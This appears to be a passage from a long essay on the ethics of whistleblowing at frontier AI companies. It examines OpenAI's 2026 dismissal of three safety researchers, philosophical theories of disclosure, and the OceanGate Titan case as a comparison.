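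OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping advanced models monitorable.

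By 9 October the two sides agreed, at least in public, on much of what the researchers had been asking for, but they disagreed about why the researchers no longer worked there.

OpenAI has not said publicly which rule each of the three broke, and their accounts of what the company told them differ.

| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | Evidence that would help |
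|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His instructions about what METR could see, and what he sent it |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She still had access from recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and opened an email by accident | Access logs, and her request to IT |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | The contact was within his job, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | The material itself, and the rules that applied to it |

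Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason orally. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not link the dismissals to METR. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the manager who spoke to Korbak explained the reason badly or the company has since changed its explanation. Korbak's work with METR presumably involved sharing non-public information with it, so OpenAI would have to show that he went further than his instructions allowed. He may have done so without realising it if the instructions were unclear.

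Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check. She says she reported the opened email within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). If the logs confirm this and there were no other grounds for dismissing her, the dismissal looks very harsh. But OpenAI says there were other grounds, and her account can't rule them out.

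Balesni's case is harder because people can disagree about whether a document is still sensitive after someone has edited it. He had been working with other companies on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, which he could hardly have done without talking to outsiders. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

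#### How strong is the case against OpenAI?

Koch and his co-authors point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers professionally and don't claim to be neutral, but the timing is embarrassing for OpenAI.

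The argument is weaker than it sounds, though, because a company that lets an auditor in can still decide which documents the auditor sees and who hands them over. If a bank hires accountants to check its books, a clerk can't send the customers' records to a different accountant and say the bank had agreed to be audited. Redwood's example complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI had given Redwood and METR access for six days after the Hugging Face attack, so it evidently trusted Redwood to some extent, but permission to examine that attack would not obviously cover private chats about Astra.

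The researchers' case would be much stronger if other employees regularly discussed similar material with outside researchers and kept their jobs, but this has not been shown. Nor has it been shown that one of the researchers sent Greenblatt a detailed description of an unreleased model, which would make their case much weaker.

The researchers may have had little legal protection, even if they behaved well. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, noted that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers. Nolan, who quotes him, thought the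 three probably wouldn't qualify for protection on the facts then known. The three say they made no unauthorised disclosure, so a law protecting such disclosures might not have helped them much either.

#### What has happened since

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They sent eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

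OpenAI could decline to answer the letter from members of Congress because it was not a subpoena. Two official inquiries into the company were under way when the dismissals became public, but neither concerned the dismissals. California's attorney general had issued a subpoena over cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. No lawsuit or settlement over the dismissals seems to have become public, although the parties could have settled privately.

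The House letter also said that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. They disagreed about how to trade safety against speed, and on the reported facts the employees didn't breach confidentiality or allege a violation.

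Their warning now looks sound. On the same day as the House letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events of the attack, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so an earlier version might have done worse. But the result suggests that better monitoring could have given staff time to step in. Outsiders can make this judgment only because the attack happened and the company had to investigate it. Without the attack, the two employees might still seem to have wanted to delay a launch for no good reason.

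### Why the argument moves to how employees handled information

Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had different concerns, but each ended up arguing about documents, chats or an email account. There are several reasons to expect such arguments when an employee alleges no violation.

A warning about danger is hard to prove or refute, but a company can fairly easily establish whether someone sent a file. A company defending a dismissal will naturally talk about the file and may not have to address the danger. It may also sincerely care more about the file than about the danger.

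Employees who want outsiders to take them seriously have to offer facts as well as judgments, and the most convincing facts are usually confidential. Giving more evidence therefore makes them more likely to break a rule, and employees who follow every rule may be able to express only general alarm.

Safety researchers are unusually exposed to accusations of disclosing confidential information because their work often involves outsiders. They ask other researchers to criticise their ideas, help auditors, and discuss shared standards with competitors. They may have to decide many times a month whether a detail is too sensitive to mention. Even a careful person will sometimes get this wrong, so an investigator who reads a year of their messages has a fair chance of finding a mistake. If a company looks only at its critics' messages, it can punish them while enforcing a reasonable rule.

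None of this shows that OpenAI used a pretext. People who think their employer is endangering the public are presumably more tempted to leak than people who are happy at work, so even an honest company that investigated every leak would dismiss more critics than enthusiasts. To tell honest enforcement from retaliation, outsiders would need to know what prompted each investigation, whether the rule was clear beforehand, and what happened to uncritical employees who did the same thing.

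The public dispute in the executive's case was about her treatment of a colleague, and nobody said that she had leaked anything. That dispute also drew attention away from whether "adult mode" was safe, and resolving the discrimination allegation would not settle that question.

Such disputes are hard to resolve in public because the information is secret. OpenAI can't publish exactly what it says the researchers shared without revealing it to competitors, and the researchers can't publish it to clear their names without doing what OpenAI accuses them of. Someone who could see the material in confidence, such as a judge or a congressional investigator, could probably decide fairly quickly whether the researchers had broken the company's rules. Deciding whether Astra was too hard to monitor would take much longer and require different experts.

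## When danger alone can justify disclosure

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 deny giving away any secrets. Suppose another employee does send a confidential file to an outsider, because it shows a danger that no law forbids. The employee has probably promised to keep such files private, and colleagues who did nothing wrong may suffer when the contents get out. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) observes that people often treat whistleblowing as needing justification, which implies that it is wrong without a good enough reason.

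A company's lawbreaking can be a reason to disclose, but other reasons do not depend on the law. An employee might appeal to the harm that disclosure could prevent, or to their own part in causing it. Both arguments work only if the employee is roughly right about the danger. An employee might also appeal to what a company owes the people it puts at risk, or to how slowly laws are made. The last two arguments can hold even when informed people disagree about the danger, so they justify more disclosures and are easier to abuse.

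### Serious harm to the public

The business ethicist Richard De George started from the premise that companies have a duty not to harm people. He concluded that an employee who learns of a serious harm may go outside the company to prevent it, under certain conditions. TU Delft teaches his criteria in a course module on whistleblowing, and Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* summarises all five:

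1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and explained the moral concern.
3. If the superior does nothing, the employee has taken the matter further up, as far as the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change.

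None of the criteria depends on whether the conduct is legal. A factory that poisons a river, for example, does the same harm whether or not the chemical is banned.

Ethics Sage treats all five conditions as necessary for disclosure to be permissible. De George himself required only serious harm and a failed attempt to fix it internally. In his view, good evidence and a real prospect of success turn permissible disclosure into a duty. An AI employee who has tried the company's channels but can't prove the danger may therefore disclose it under De George's version but not under Ethics Sage's.

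The criteria have been influential, and W. Michael Hoffman and Mark Schwartz devoted a commentary to them, *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015). The word "will" makes them hard to apply to AI, because a new model usually *might* do serious harm. Reading "will" as near certainty rules out almost every warning that comes before an accident, but counting any chance of harm would make the criteria cover every car and most medicines.

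A sensible reading is that the employee should multiply the size of the harm by its probability and compare the result with the harm the disclosure would do. Suppose an employee thinks that releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths. That averages ten deaths, so a report to a regulator that delays the release by a few weeks is easy to justify. But if the true chance is one in a million, the average is a hundredth of a death, and the same report looks like an overreaction. The argument depends on the estimate, which is a reason to side with the stricter version and require some evidence, though not proof, even for permission. Documentation matters more for an estimated probability than for a fault like failing car brakes, which anyone can test.

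The internal steps can also take too long. An employee who has to persuade a manager, then an executive and then the board may not finish before the model is released. De George presumably includes these steps because people inside the company can often fix a problem with less harm. That reason doesn't apply when they plainly can't fix it in time or are the ones hiding it.

### The employee's own part in a wrong

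The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that theories like De George's fit badly with what people know about actual whistleblowers. The theories are about preventing harm, but whistleblowers rarely prevent it. Many of them reveal a wrong after the damage is done, or one that threatens nobody's safety. They also tend to suffer heavily for speaking out, which is odd if they are only doing what ordinary decency requires. Defenders of these theories reply that Davis misunderstood them and misread some of the famous cases.

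Davis proposed that the duty to disclose comes from complicity. For Davis, an employee has this duty if they belong voluntarily to a legitimate organisation, learn through their job that it is doing something seriously wrong, and their work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal what they know. The duty holds even if disclosure is unlikely to stop the wrong. Davis also requires the employee's beliefs about the wrong and their own contribution to be justified and true.

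Under Davis's theory, people can be complicit only in an actual wrong, and helping to impose a debatable risk usually doesn't contribute to one. If informed and reasonable people could have made the decision, a tester who carries it out has only helped with something the tester dislikes. The theory can be used to determine who has to speak out once a risk is unacceptable, but not whether the risk is unacceptable. A tester who sincerely mistakes a debatable choice for a wrong has no duty to speak out under the theory, although most people would forgive the mistake.

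The exception is an employee whose work makes a risk look smaller than it is. For example, a tester might sign a statement that a model "passed dangerous-capability testing", knowing customers will assume the testing took the usual eight weeks when it took two. Two weeks of testing may be defensible, but the tester's signature helps to mislead customers, which isn't defensible.

An employee can avoid complicity by refusing the work or resigning. If the point is to stop taking part, it is hard to see why they must also tell anyone. Davis has a fair answer in some cases, because a person's work can go on contributing after they leave. If an engineer who designed the locks on a server room resigns, the company still relies on those locks, and the engineer knows something about them that the next one may not. The answer is less convincing for a tester whose managers heard their advice and ignored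 it.

### What a company owes the people it puts at risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a claim not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. If everyone could veto any risk to themselves, ordinary life would stop, since nobody could drive a car. Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it forms part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, and not just to the advantage of society overall. For example, lorries endanger cyclists, but they also deliver the food cyclists eat, and their drivers have to obey traffic laws that protect cyclists.

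This principle concerns which risks are acceptable, so it needs another premise to support disclosure. People can't question the justification for a risk they don't know about. Whoever imposes a risk therefore owes the people exposed to it the relevant facts, and if the company withholds them, an employee may provide them.

The argument applies even if the company made a reasonable choice. Suppose a landlord stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats. A fire officer might find the arrangement reasonable, but the tenants upstairs would still have a complaint if nobody had told them. They might want to move out, or at least ask why the fireworks have to be there.

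With AI, though, billions of people may be in the tenants' position, and they can't move out. Most of them couldn't judge a dangerous-capability test if an employee published one. Telling them about a risk doesn't obtain their consent to it, and may only frighten some of them about something they can't change. But they can vote, complain, buy a competitor's product or ask a regulator to investigate. So their claim is better understood as a claim to have someone competent examine the risk on their behalf. That makes a report to a public body easier to defend than a leak to a newspaper, at least where a suitable body exists.

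People's claim to be told about a danger also ends where telling them would make it worse. Those who would suffer if thieves stole a model have an interest in hearing that its security is poor, but a much stronger interest in keeping the specific weaknesses from the thieves.

### When the law has not caught up

Legislators usually regulate a technology after they understand it, and sometimes only after an accident. When a technology changes quickly, the lack of a rule is weak evidence that anyone has found the conduct acceptable. Legislators also need facts to write a good rule, and the companies hold most of the facts about frontier AI. An employee who gives legislators those facts may therefore be helping them make better law, even though the employer has broken no existing law.

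Delmas (2015) reaches a related conclusion about leaks of government secrets. She thinks they are presumptively wrong but can be justified if the leaker takes care and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. The comparison with companies is imperfect, because citizens are supposed to supervise their government but have no similar claim over most of what a private firm does. Still, deciding how much danger strangers should face is closer to a government's work than setting prices is, and governments already do it for medicines and aircraft.

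Legislators also sometimes deliberately leave an activity unregulated because they think rules would do more harm than good. Three states have now passed laws on frontier AI without saying how long tests must last. In 2022, an employee could plausibly have said that lawmakers hadn't thought about the subject, but can hardly say so now.

This leaves the narrower and probably sound argument that a choice not to regulate is only as good as the information behind it. If legislators let developers decide how long to test because they believed testing lasted months, they would want to know that one developer had stopped after two weeks. This argument does not settle the dispute over whether an employee must respect a decision that lawmakers made with all the facts.

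### OceanGate, on what people knew in 2018

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built Titan, a five-person submersible, to take paying passengers 4,000 metres down to the wreck of the Titanic. Titan's hull was made largely of carbon fibre. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, the company avoided having the vessel certified, partly because no certification standards existed for such a hull. OceanGate also planned to have a Bahamian entity own the vessel and to operate it only outside US waters.

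David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, told Good Morning America (2024) that Stockton Rush, the chief executive, had asked him to inspect the vessel. In his quality inspection report for OceanGate (2018), dated 18 January, Lochridge recorded visible gaps and separated layers in pieces cut from the ends of the hull. A coating prevented him from examining the outside of the hull itself. The engineering director had refused to show him pressure-test records for the viewport, the window at the front. Lochridge also noted missing bolts, and flooring that kept burning and gave off toxic fumes when exposed to a flame. He asked for a scan of the hull and its glued joints before anyone dived in the vessel.

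OceanGate dismissed Lochridge the next day. In a draft lawsuit that OSHA (2023) kept in its case file, the company wrote that he was not an engineer and had refused to believe its lead engineer, who thought that acoustic monitoring and gradual testing would detect problems better than a scan. According to the draft, Rush asked Lochridge whether he could accept the company's plans, and Lochridge replied that he couldn't and would not authorise crewed tests without a scan. The company wrote that it ended his employment "based on" that position.

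On 6 February Lochridge complained to OSHA. His first email, in correspondence released by OSHA (2018), named no safety rule that OceanGate had broken. He wrote that the manufacturer had certified the viewport only to 1,000 metres, and that OceanGate planned to take it to 4,000 metres with paying passengers who did not know about his concerns.

OSHA took the case under the Seaman's Protection Act and told the Coast Guard about it. OceanGate then threatened to sue Lochridge, and later served him with a summons. It considered his talking to OSHA a breach of confidentiality. In late August the OSHA investigator told Lochridge that he had not started actively investigating because he had older complaints to finish. The parties settled in November, and OSHA closed the case in December. In June 2023 Titan imploded on its way to the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Rush.

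The implosion is weaker evidence for Lochridge's report than it seems, because the hull he inspected wasn't the one that imploded. OceanGate had taken the first hull out of service in 2019 after it was damaged, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report (2025). The viewport doesn't seem to have been the cause. gCaptain reports that the Coast Guard thought the hull probably failed at a glued joint near the front or in the carbon fibre close by. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026) attributes the accident to several factors. Lochridge had been worried about carbon fibre and glue, so the failure was broadly the kind he feared. But whether a complaint is justified doesn't depend on whether the submarine comes back safely.

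#### The evidence he had

The best evidence of danger in 2018 was the viewport on OceanGate's submersible. OceanGate planned to use it at four times the depth its maker would certify. Certified limits include a safety margin, so this did not prove that the window would break, but a passenger would obviously want to know.

The evidence about the hull was less clear. Lochridge acknowledged in his report that manufacturers expect some gaps in the end sections, which is why they cut them off. He wanted a scan to find out whether the hull was sound, and did not claim to know that it wasn't. OceanGate's alternative was acoustic monitoring, which an honest engineer might have preferred. But acoustic monitoring detects the sound of a hull cracking under pressure, so it can give a warning only once damage has begun, perhaps with people inside. The company could also have used both methods.

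On 27 March 2018, the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, sent OceanGate a letter that, according to Aerossurance, echoed Lochridge's worry about certification. The letter is among the exhibits on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page. It came after his complaint, so he could not have relied on it in February, but it suggests that his view wasn't eccentric.

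OceanGate attacked Lochridge's motives, alleging that he had engineered his own dismissal weeks after the company helped him obtain permanent residence, and that he had wiped his work laptop. A government lawyer who read the company's response wrote that the alleged facts "give me some pause", but also thought OSHA could treat OceanGate's lawsuit as further retaliation. The allegations matter to whether Lochridge deserved his job back, but they don't change the depth to which the manufacturer had certified the viewport.

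#### How the four arguments apply

Lochridge's complaint largely meets De George's criteria. The potential harm was death, and he had put his concerns in writing to the chief executive and other senior managers. There is no sign that he went to the board, which would count against him on a strict reading, but OceanGate dismissed him within a day of his report. He had photographs and a fact about the viewport that an investigator could confirm with one telephone call. Even a one in ten chance that he was right about the hull would have justified scanning it before people went down in it. Because he went to a government agency rather than the press, OceanGate would have lost little if he had been wrong.

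Davis's theory fits Lochridge's refusal to authorise crewed tests better than it fits his complaint. Signing the authorisation would have meant vouching for a vessel he distrusted. By February he no longer worked at OceanGate, and the company was going ahead without his approval. He may still have felt responsible because he had helped to develop its diving operations, but by then his contribution to this particular danger was slight.

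The passengers had the strongest claim to be told. Anyone who signed OceanGate's expedition waiver would have known that diving is dangerous in general, but would not have been agreeing to sit behind a window certified for a quarter of the depth. Unlike people affected by an AI model, the passengers could have stayed on the ship, so knowing about the window would have given them a real choice. This argument would have supported telling them directly, and the case for doing so was strong by late August, when OSHA was still not investigating. Rush's willingness to dive in Titan himself shows that he believed in it, but not that his passengers knew what he knew about the window.

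The law also had a gap in 2018, though investigators described it fully only later. The U.S. Coast Guard listed an inadequate regulatory framework for submersibles and novel vessels among the contributing factors, along with an ineffective whistleblower process. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, criticised the company's engineering in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). It also found that the rules for small passenger vessels had "enabled" OceanGate to operate Titan unsafely, according to 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage*. Lochridge's report would have shown officials in 2018 what the law allowed someone to build.

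OceanGate is an imperfect example of lawful conduct. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable*, the Coast Guard found that the company used intimidation and allowances meant for scientific work to avoid scrutiny. Marine Technology News lists the misrepresentation of paying passengers as "mission specialists" among the causes investigators identified. Lochridge's warning did not depend on any of this, and a regulator who followed it up might have discovered the misconduct.

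Lochridge told the Coast Guard's hearing that following up his complaint might have saved lives, Sanchez and Hurley reported for CNN. The investigators thought it might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic plans, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. Both judgments are guesses about what Rush would have done. Among other remedies, the investigators proposed a formal agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA on handling such complaints, gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* reports. Lochridge couldn't have known in February 2018 that nobody would act, so the failure to follow up doesn't count against his decision to complain.

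### What employees could disclose in cases A, B and C

An AI employee will seldom have evidence as clear as a viewport's depth rating. The four arguments therefore support less in cases A, B and C than they did for Lochridge, and they support different things.

| Argument | Case A: shorter tests | Case B: weaker security than advised | Case C: training a stronger model | What it mainly supports disclosing |
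|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | With evidence that short tests miss serious dangers | If theft is a realistic threat and would do grave harm | Rarely, because the danger is too uncertain | Facts, with enough opinion to explain them |
| Complicity | If the tester vouches for the results | If staff must assure others that the weights are safe | Hardly ever, since staff can decline the work | Facts about the employee's own work |
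| Consent | Yes | In general terms only | Yes, but mostly to a public body | Facts |
| Legal gap | Yes, to lawmakers or regulators | Yes, in confidence | Yes, to lawmakers or regulators | Facts, and expert opinion about what they mean |

In case A, the fact that testing took two weeks is enough for the arguments from consent and the legal gap, because neither requires two weeks to be too short. The harm argument needs evidence that two weeks is too short. Suppose testers found the worst flaw in each of the company's last three models after the second week. Then there is a definite reason to expect a two-week schedule to miss something, and an employee who can document the pattern comes much closer to meeting De George's fourth criterion.

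The harm argument is probably strongest in case B, because the security team's advice is already in writing and managers have read it. But the recipient matters more here than in the other cases, because publishing the advice in full would defeat the purpose of the disclosure. An employee could show the advice to a government agency that can keep it secret, and tell the public at most that the company had rejected it.

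Case C is difficult because it rests heavily on predictions. But training has already begun and safety staff objected beforehand, and lawmakers considering limits on the pace of development could use both facts. The employee should normally leave out the names of the colleagues who objected, since they may have spoken frankly because they expected privacy.

Voicing an opinion needs less justification than disclosing a fact, because an employee can usually do it without giving away a secret, as *Pacing the Frontier* did. If an agreement forbids even that, the harm argument still supports breaking it, but only weakly, since an unsupported opinion seldom prevents much harm. Facts are more useful but more damaging to the company, so an employee should disclose only those the purpose requires. In case A, a list of the dates on which testing started and stopped would give a regulator most of what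 it needs and be of almost no use to a competitor.

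## The objection that lawful decisions belong to managers and legislators

Managers at an AI company have the job of deciding how long to test a model, and legislators have the job of deciding how much freedom to give those managers. An employee who discloses a lawful decision because it seems too dangerous has neither job. The employee may be right about the danger, but that doesn't give them authority over the decision, just as a passenger who is right that the pilot should turn back has no authority to fly the plane.

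### Why managers should decide

A company's leaders answer for their decisions. If a launch goes badly, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders can usually replace the board. Nobody can dismiss an anonymous employee whose leak delays a launch, even if the delay does more harm than the launch would have.

Managers also tend to see more of the evidence. The tester in case A knows that the company cut testing from eight weeks to two. The managers may also know that an outside laboratory is running the missing tests, or that only a few hundred customers will get the model at first. The political theorist Rahul Sagar similarly argues that people who leak government secrets seldom know what constraints the decision-makers faced or what all the consequences of a disclosure will be. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, reply that this asks too much, since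 every choice under uncertainty rests on partial information. They think that evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can outweigh the leaker's ignorance of the rest. That doesn't much help the tester in case A, who has evidence of neither.

A better reply is that senior people don't always know more. Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of “Going Public”* (2019) points out that people inside a government agency have detailed knowledge of its work that voters and members of Congress cannot have. Similarly, a tester may know that half the tests crashed, while the chief executive has read only a one-page summary that leaves this out. Managers' broader view is therefore a good reason to ask them for an explanation before disclosing anything, but a weaker reason to stay silent if they refuse to give one.

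The argument from confidentiality doesn't depend on managers being wiser than their staff. Suppose 200 employees know about a sensible decision, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is reckless enough to disclose. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is about 98%. The most alarmed person in the company then effectively decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

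The real figure would be lower, because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes and most people are afraid of losing their jobs. But a company that expected leaks would probably tell fewer people about its decisions and write less down. It might start by keeping things from its safety staff, who would then be less able to stop a bad decision from inside. It might also show less to outside evaluators.

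Some would say that an employee who has promised confidentiality shouldn't weigh the danger at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called some duties "exclusionary" because they give a person a reason to disregard the considerations on the other side. A football referee who thinks the offside rule is silly still has to apply it. Delmas considers this view in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* and answers that a promise's moral force depends partly on its content, since no promise binds anyone to keep a gangster's murder secret. This shows that a serious wrong can override a promise, but not that a decision reasonable people could defend can do so. Colleagues and investors have also relied on the promise, and many of them may support the decision.

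### Why legislators should decide

Suppose a state legislature considers a bill requiring thirty days of testing before any release. It hears from developers and their critics, and votes the bill down. An employee who thinks this was a terrible mistake then leaks internal documents, hoping that public anger will force the company to test for thirty days anyway. If this works, the employee will have imposed a rule that elected representatives refused to make. Other citizens who wanted the bill had no company documents to leak, so they had to accept the defeat.

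Philosophers who write about leaks of government secrets take this objection seriously. Delmas calls such leaks "political vigilantism", meaning that the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. In a democracy this is normally wrong, because citizens have decided together who holds which powers. Sagar similarly complains that the people who disclose and publish secrets are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives" (quoted in Manosevitz's review of *Secrets and Leaks*). US whistleblower law for federal employees also generally does not protect mere disagreement with lawful policy decisions.

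It can be hard to tell what a legislature has decided, though. According to Aftergood's (2014) review of *Secrets and Leaks*, both houses of Congress passed a bill in 2000 that would have made any unauthorised disclosure of classified information a felony, but President Clinton vetoed it. Someone who looked only at the statute book might think Congress hadn't wanted such a law. An AI developer that cites the absence of a testing rule should be able to say who rejected one and why.

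### Sagar, Delmas and Boot on lawful government programmes

Most of this literature is about Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who in 2013 gave journalists documents about its secret surveillance. One programme collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. All three branches of government had approved it, though federal judges later disagreed about whether it was legal.

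Sagar accepts some leaks. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that neither Congress nor the courts can supervise secret programmes well, so the public learns of concealed wrongdoing mainly through leaks. He would still keep leaks illegal, because no single official can be sure which disclosures will serve the public. But he thinks an official may break the law if the disclosure meets five conditions, which Aftergood quotes. The disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, not threaten public safety disproportionately, and be as limited as possible. The official must also make it publicly, though Sagar accepts anonymity in cases of gross wrongdoing. The abstract of the relevant chapter, *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, adds that the wrongdoing must pose an immediate and serious threat to the public interest.

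Whether a lawful programme can meet these conditions depends on what counts as an abuse. Aftergood thought that Snowden had met most of them, partly because so many people regarded the bulk collection of telephone records as an abuse. Sagar (2015) disagreed a year later in *Against Moral Absolutism*, where he defined abuse as "the violation of law" and concluded that Snowden had exposed lawful programmes. He argued that an official who merely objects to a policy should resign, because the official volunteered to handle secrets and other citizens will bear the consequences of a leak. He allowed that one could take the lack of public debate about the telephone records to justify disclosing that programme, but not the methods behind it.

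Appleby (2014), in *Grey zone*, reads Sagar's book as also counting breaches of the spirit of the law, and thinks this makes the test worse. People disagree about what the spirit of a law is, and even its letter may be too difficult for a non-lawyer. An AI developer might publish the safety framework that a state requires but fill it with platitudes. It is unclear whether an employee who reported this would be reporting an abuse in Sagar's sense. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, finds Sagar's recommendations impractical and too restrictive, and thinks Sagar overestimates the damage that leaks do.

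Delmas is more permissive. She thinks a leak should expose either serious wrongdoing that the state is concealing or a concealed state policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally have tried lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and should take serious precautions to limit the harm, such as editing the documents and choosing recipients carefully. She offers these as considerations that hold other things being equal, not as strict requirements.

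A lawful programme can clearly qualify under Delmas's conditions. She thinks reasonable disagreement about whether the surveillance was legal doesn't weaken Snowden's case, because the public should have known about it either way. Her example of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked a count of deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, is less helpful. Keeping such a count wasn't wrong, but the White House had denied having one, so the leak also exposed a falsehood.

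Boot, in *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019), argues for a "public interest" defence for people who leak classified documents. Leaking would remain a crime, but a leaker could escape punishment by meeting three conditions. The leaker must reasonably believe that disclosure serves the public interest better than secrecy does, must have used other channels first where these were workable, and must try to minimise the harm. A leaker who fails the first condition would have no defence, while one who meets it but fails another could at most receive a lighter sentence.

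Boot defines the public interest as the conditions that everyone needs to pursue their own plans, such as human rights, the rule of law and political accountability. He also expects the leaker to have reasonable grounds for thinking that the information reveals grave wrongdoing. Even a lawful programme can meet this requirement because of how the government kept it secret, rather than because it was a bad idea, since Boot counts some secrecy as a wrong in itself. A government that hides a programme affecting fundamental rights prevents citizens from debating it, even if many of them would have approved.

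None of the three thinks that an official may disclose a secret simply because they disagree with a policy. To rely on Delmas or Boot, an AI employee has to show that the public lacked information it needed.

### What carries over to a private company

If leaking a state secret is wrong mainly because citizens decided who should hold the state's powers, that reason does not apply to leaking a frontier developer's secret, because citizens did not elect its managers. Delmas herself sets corporate whistleblowers apart, because they usually report misconduct to the authorities and often stay within the law.

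The system of confidentiality in general has democratic backing, as a defender of the company could reply, because legislators wrote the laws that let companies own trade secrets and hold employees to their contracts. But a legislature that lets companies keep secrets hasn't approved of everything they might keep secret.

Companies also have a separate claim, based on property and contract, that doesn't depend on votes. The company paid the employee partly in return for confidentiality, and investors may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing methods that a leak would give to competitors for free. These are strong reasons not to disclose a model's architecture, but much weaker reasons not to disclose how many days the company spent testing it.

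Sagar's advice to resign suits AI employees better than it suits spies. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer can probably find another well-paid job, and no longer has to help with a project they object to. But if the researcher keeps their promise of confidentiality, the public learns nothing new, and the company loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

It is also harder to say that people who might die because of a badly tested model authorised the secrecy of the company that built it. They have no vote in the company, and many live in countries whose governments have no power over it. American voters, by contrast, could in principle have elected a government that would end the surveillance of their telephone records.

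### Whether authority to decide includes authority to hide

Even if managers have the right to make a decision, that right doesn't entitle them to hide the facts from people who could regulate it. Similarly, a restaurant owner decides how to run the kitchen but can't lock out the health inspector.

But legislators gave the inspector a right to enter. Where they have given nobody a right to see a developer's test records, they have arguably left them private. States that require developers to publish some information could have required more. Legislators can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

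But legislators can't ask for what they don't know exists. Appleby reports that Sagar himself makes this argument about Congress. A list of required disclosures also sets a minimum, and there is little reason to think its drafters meant to keep regulators from hearing anything else. People who hold secrets tend to keep too many. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012, a government panel that reviews classification decisions overturned them completely in 27% of its cases and partly in another 41%. The panel probably saw the more doubtful cases, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of secrets are unnecessary. Still, AI companies have no such panel, and they have commercial as well as security reasons for secrecy.

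Sagar debated the principle with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who published their exchange as *Critical Comments by Rahul Sagar on My Post on Kinsley* (2014). Goldsmith had written that government action hidden from the public is presumptively illegitimate. Sagar objected that people can authorise their representatives to keep secrets, and surely want the president to do so with nuclear launch codes. Goldsmith answered that secrecy in a democracy still needs special justification, because people "cannot govern what they do not know". Sagar is right about the codes, but everyone knows they exist and why the president keeps them secret. The public might similarly agree that developers should hide the details of their security, but it hasn't agreed to let them hide that managers overruled the security team, because it doesn't know this happens.

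### Whether legislators without the facts have chosen

Legislators who lacked an important fact may not have made the choice that a company attributes to them. Appleby makes this point about the surveillance that Snowden revealed. If a vague statute authorised the surveillance, Americans had not endorsed it, because the statute probably didn't make clear what it allowed.

If taken too far, the argument that legislators lacked information would undermine every law, since no legislature knows everything relevant and an employee could always find one more document it hadn't read. Legislators often know that they are missing information and vote anyway, because waiting can also do harm.

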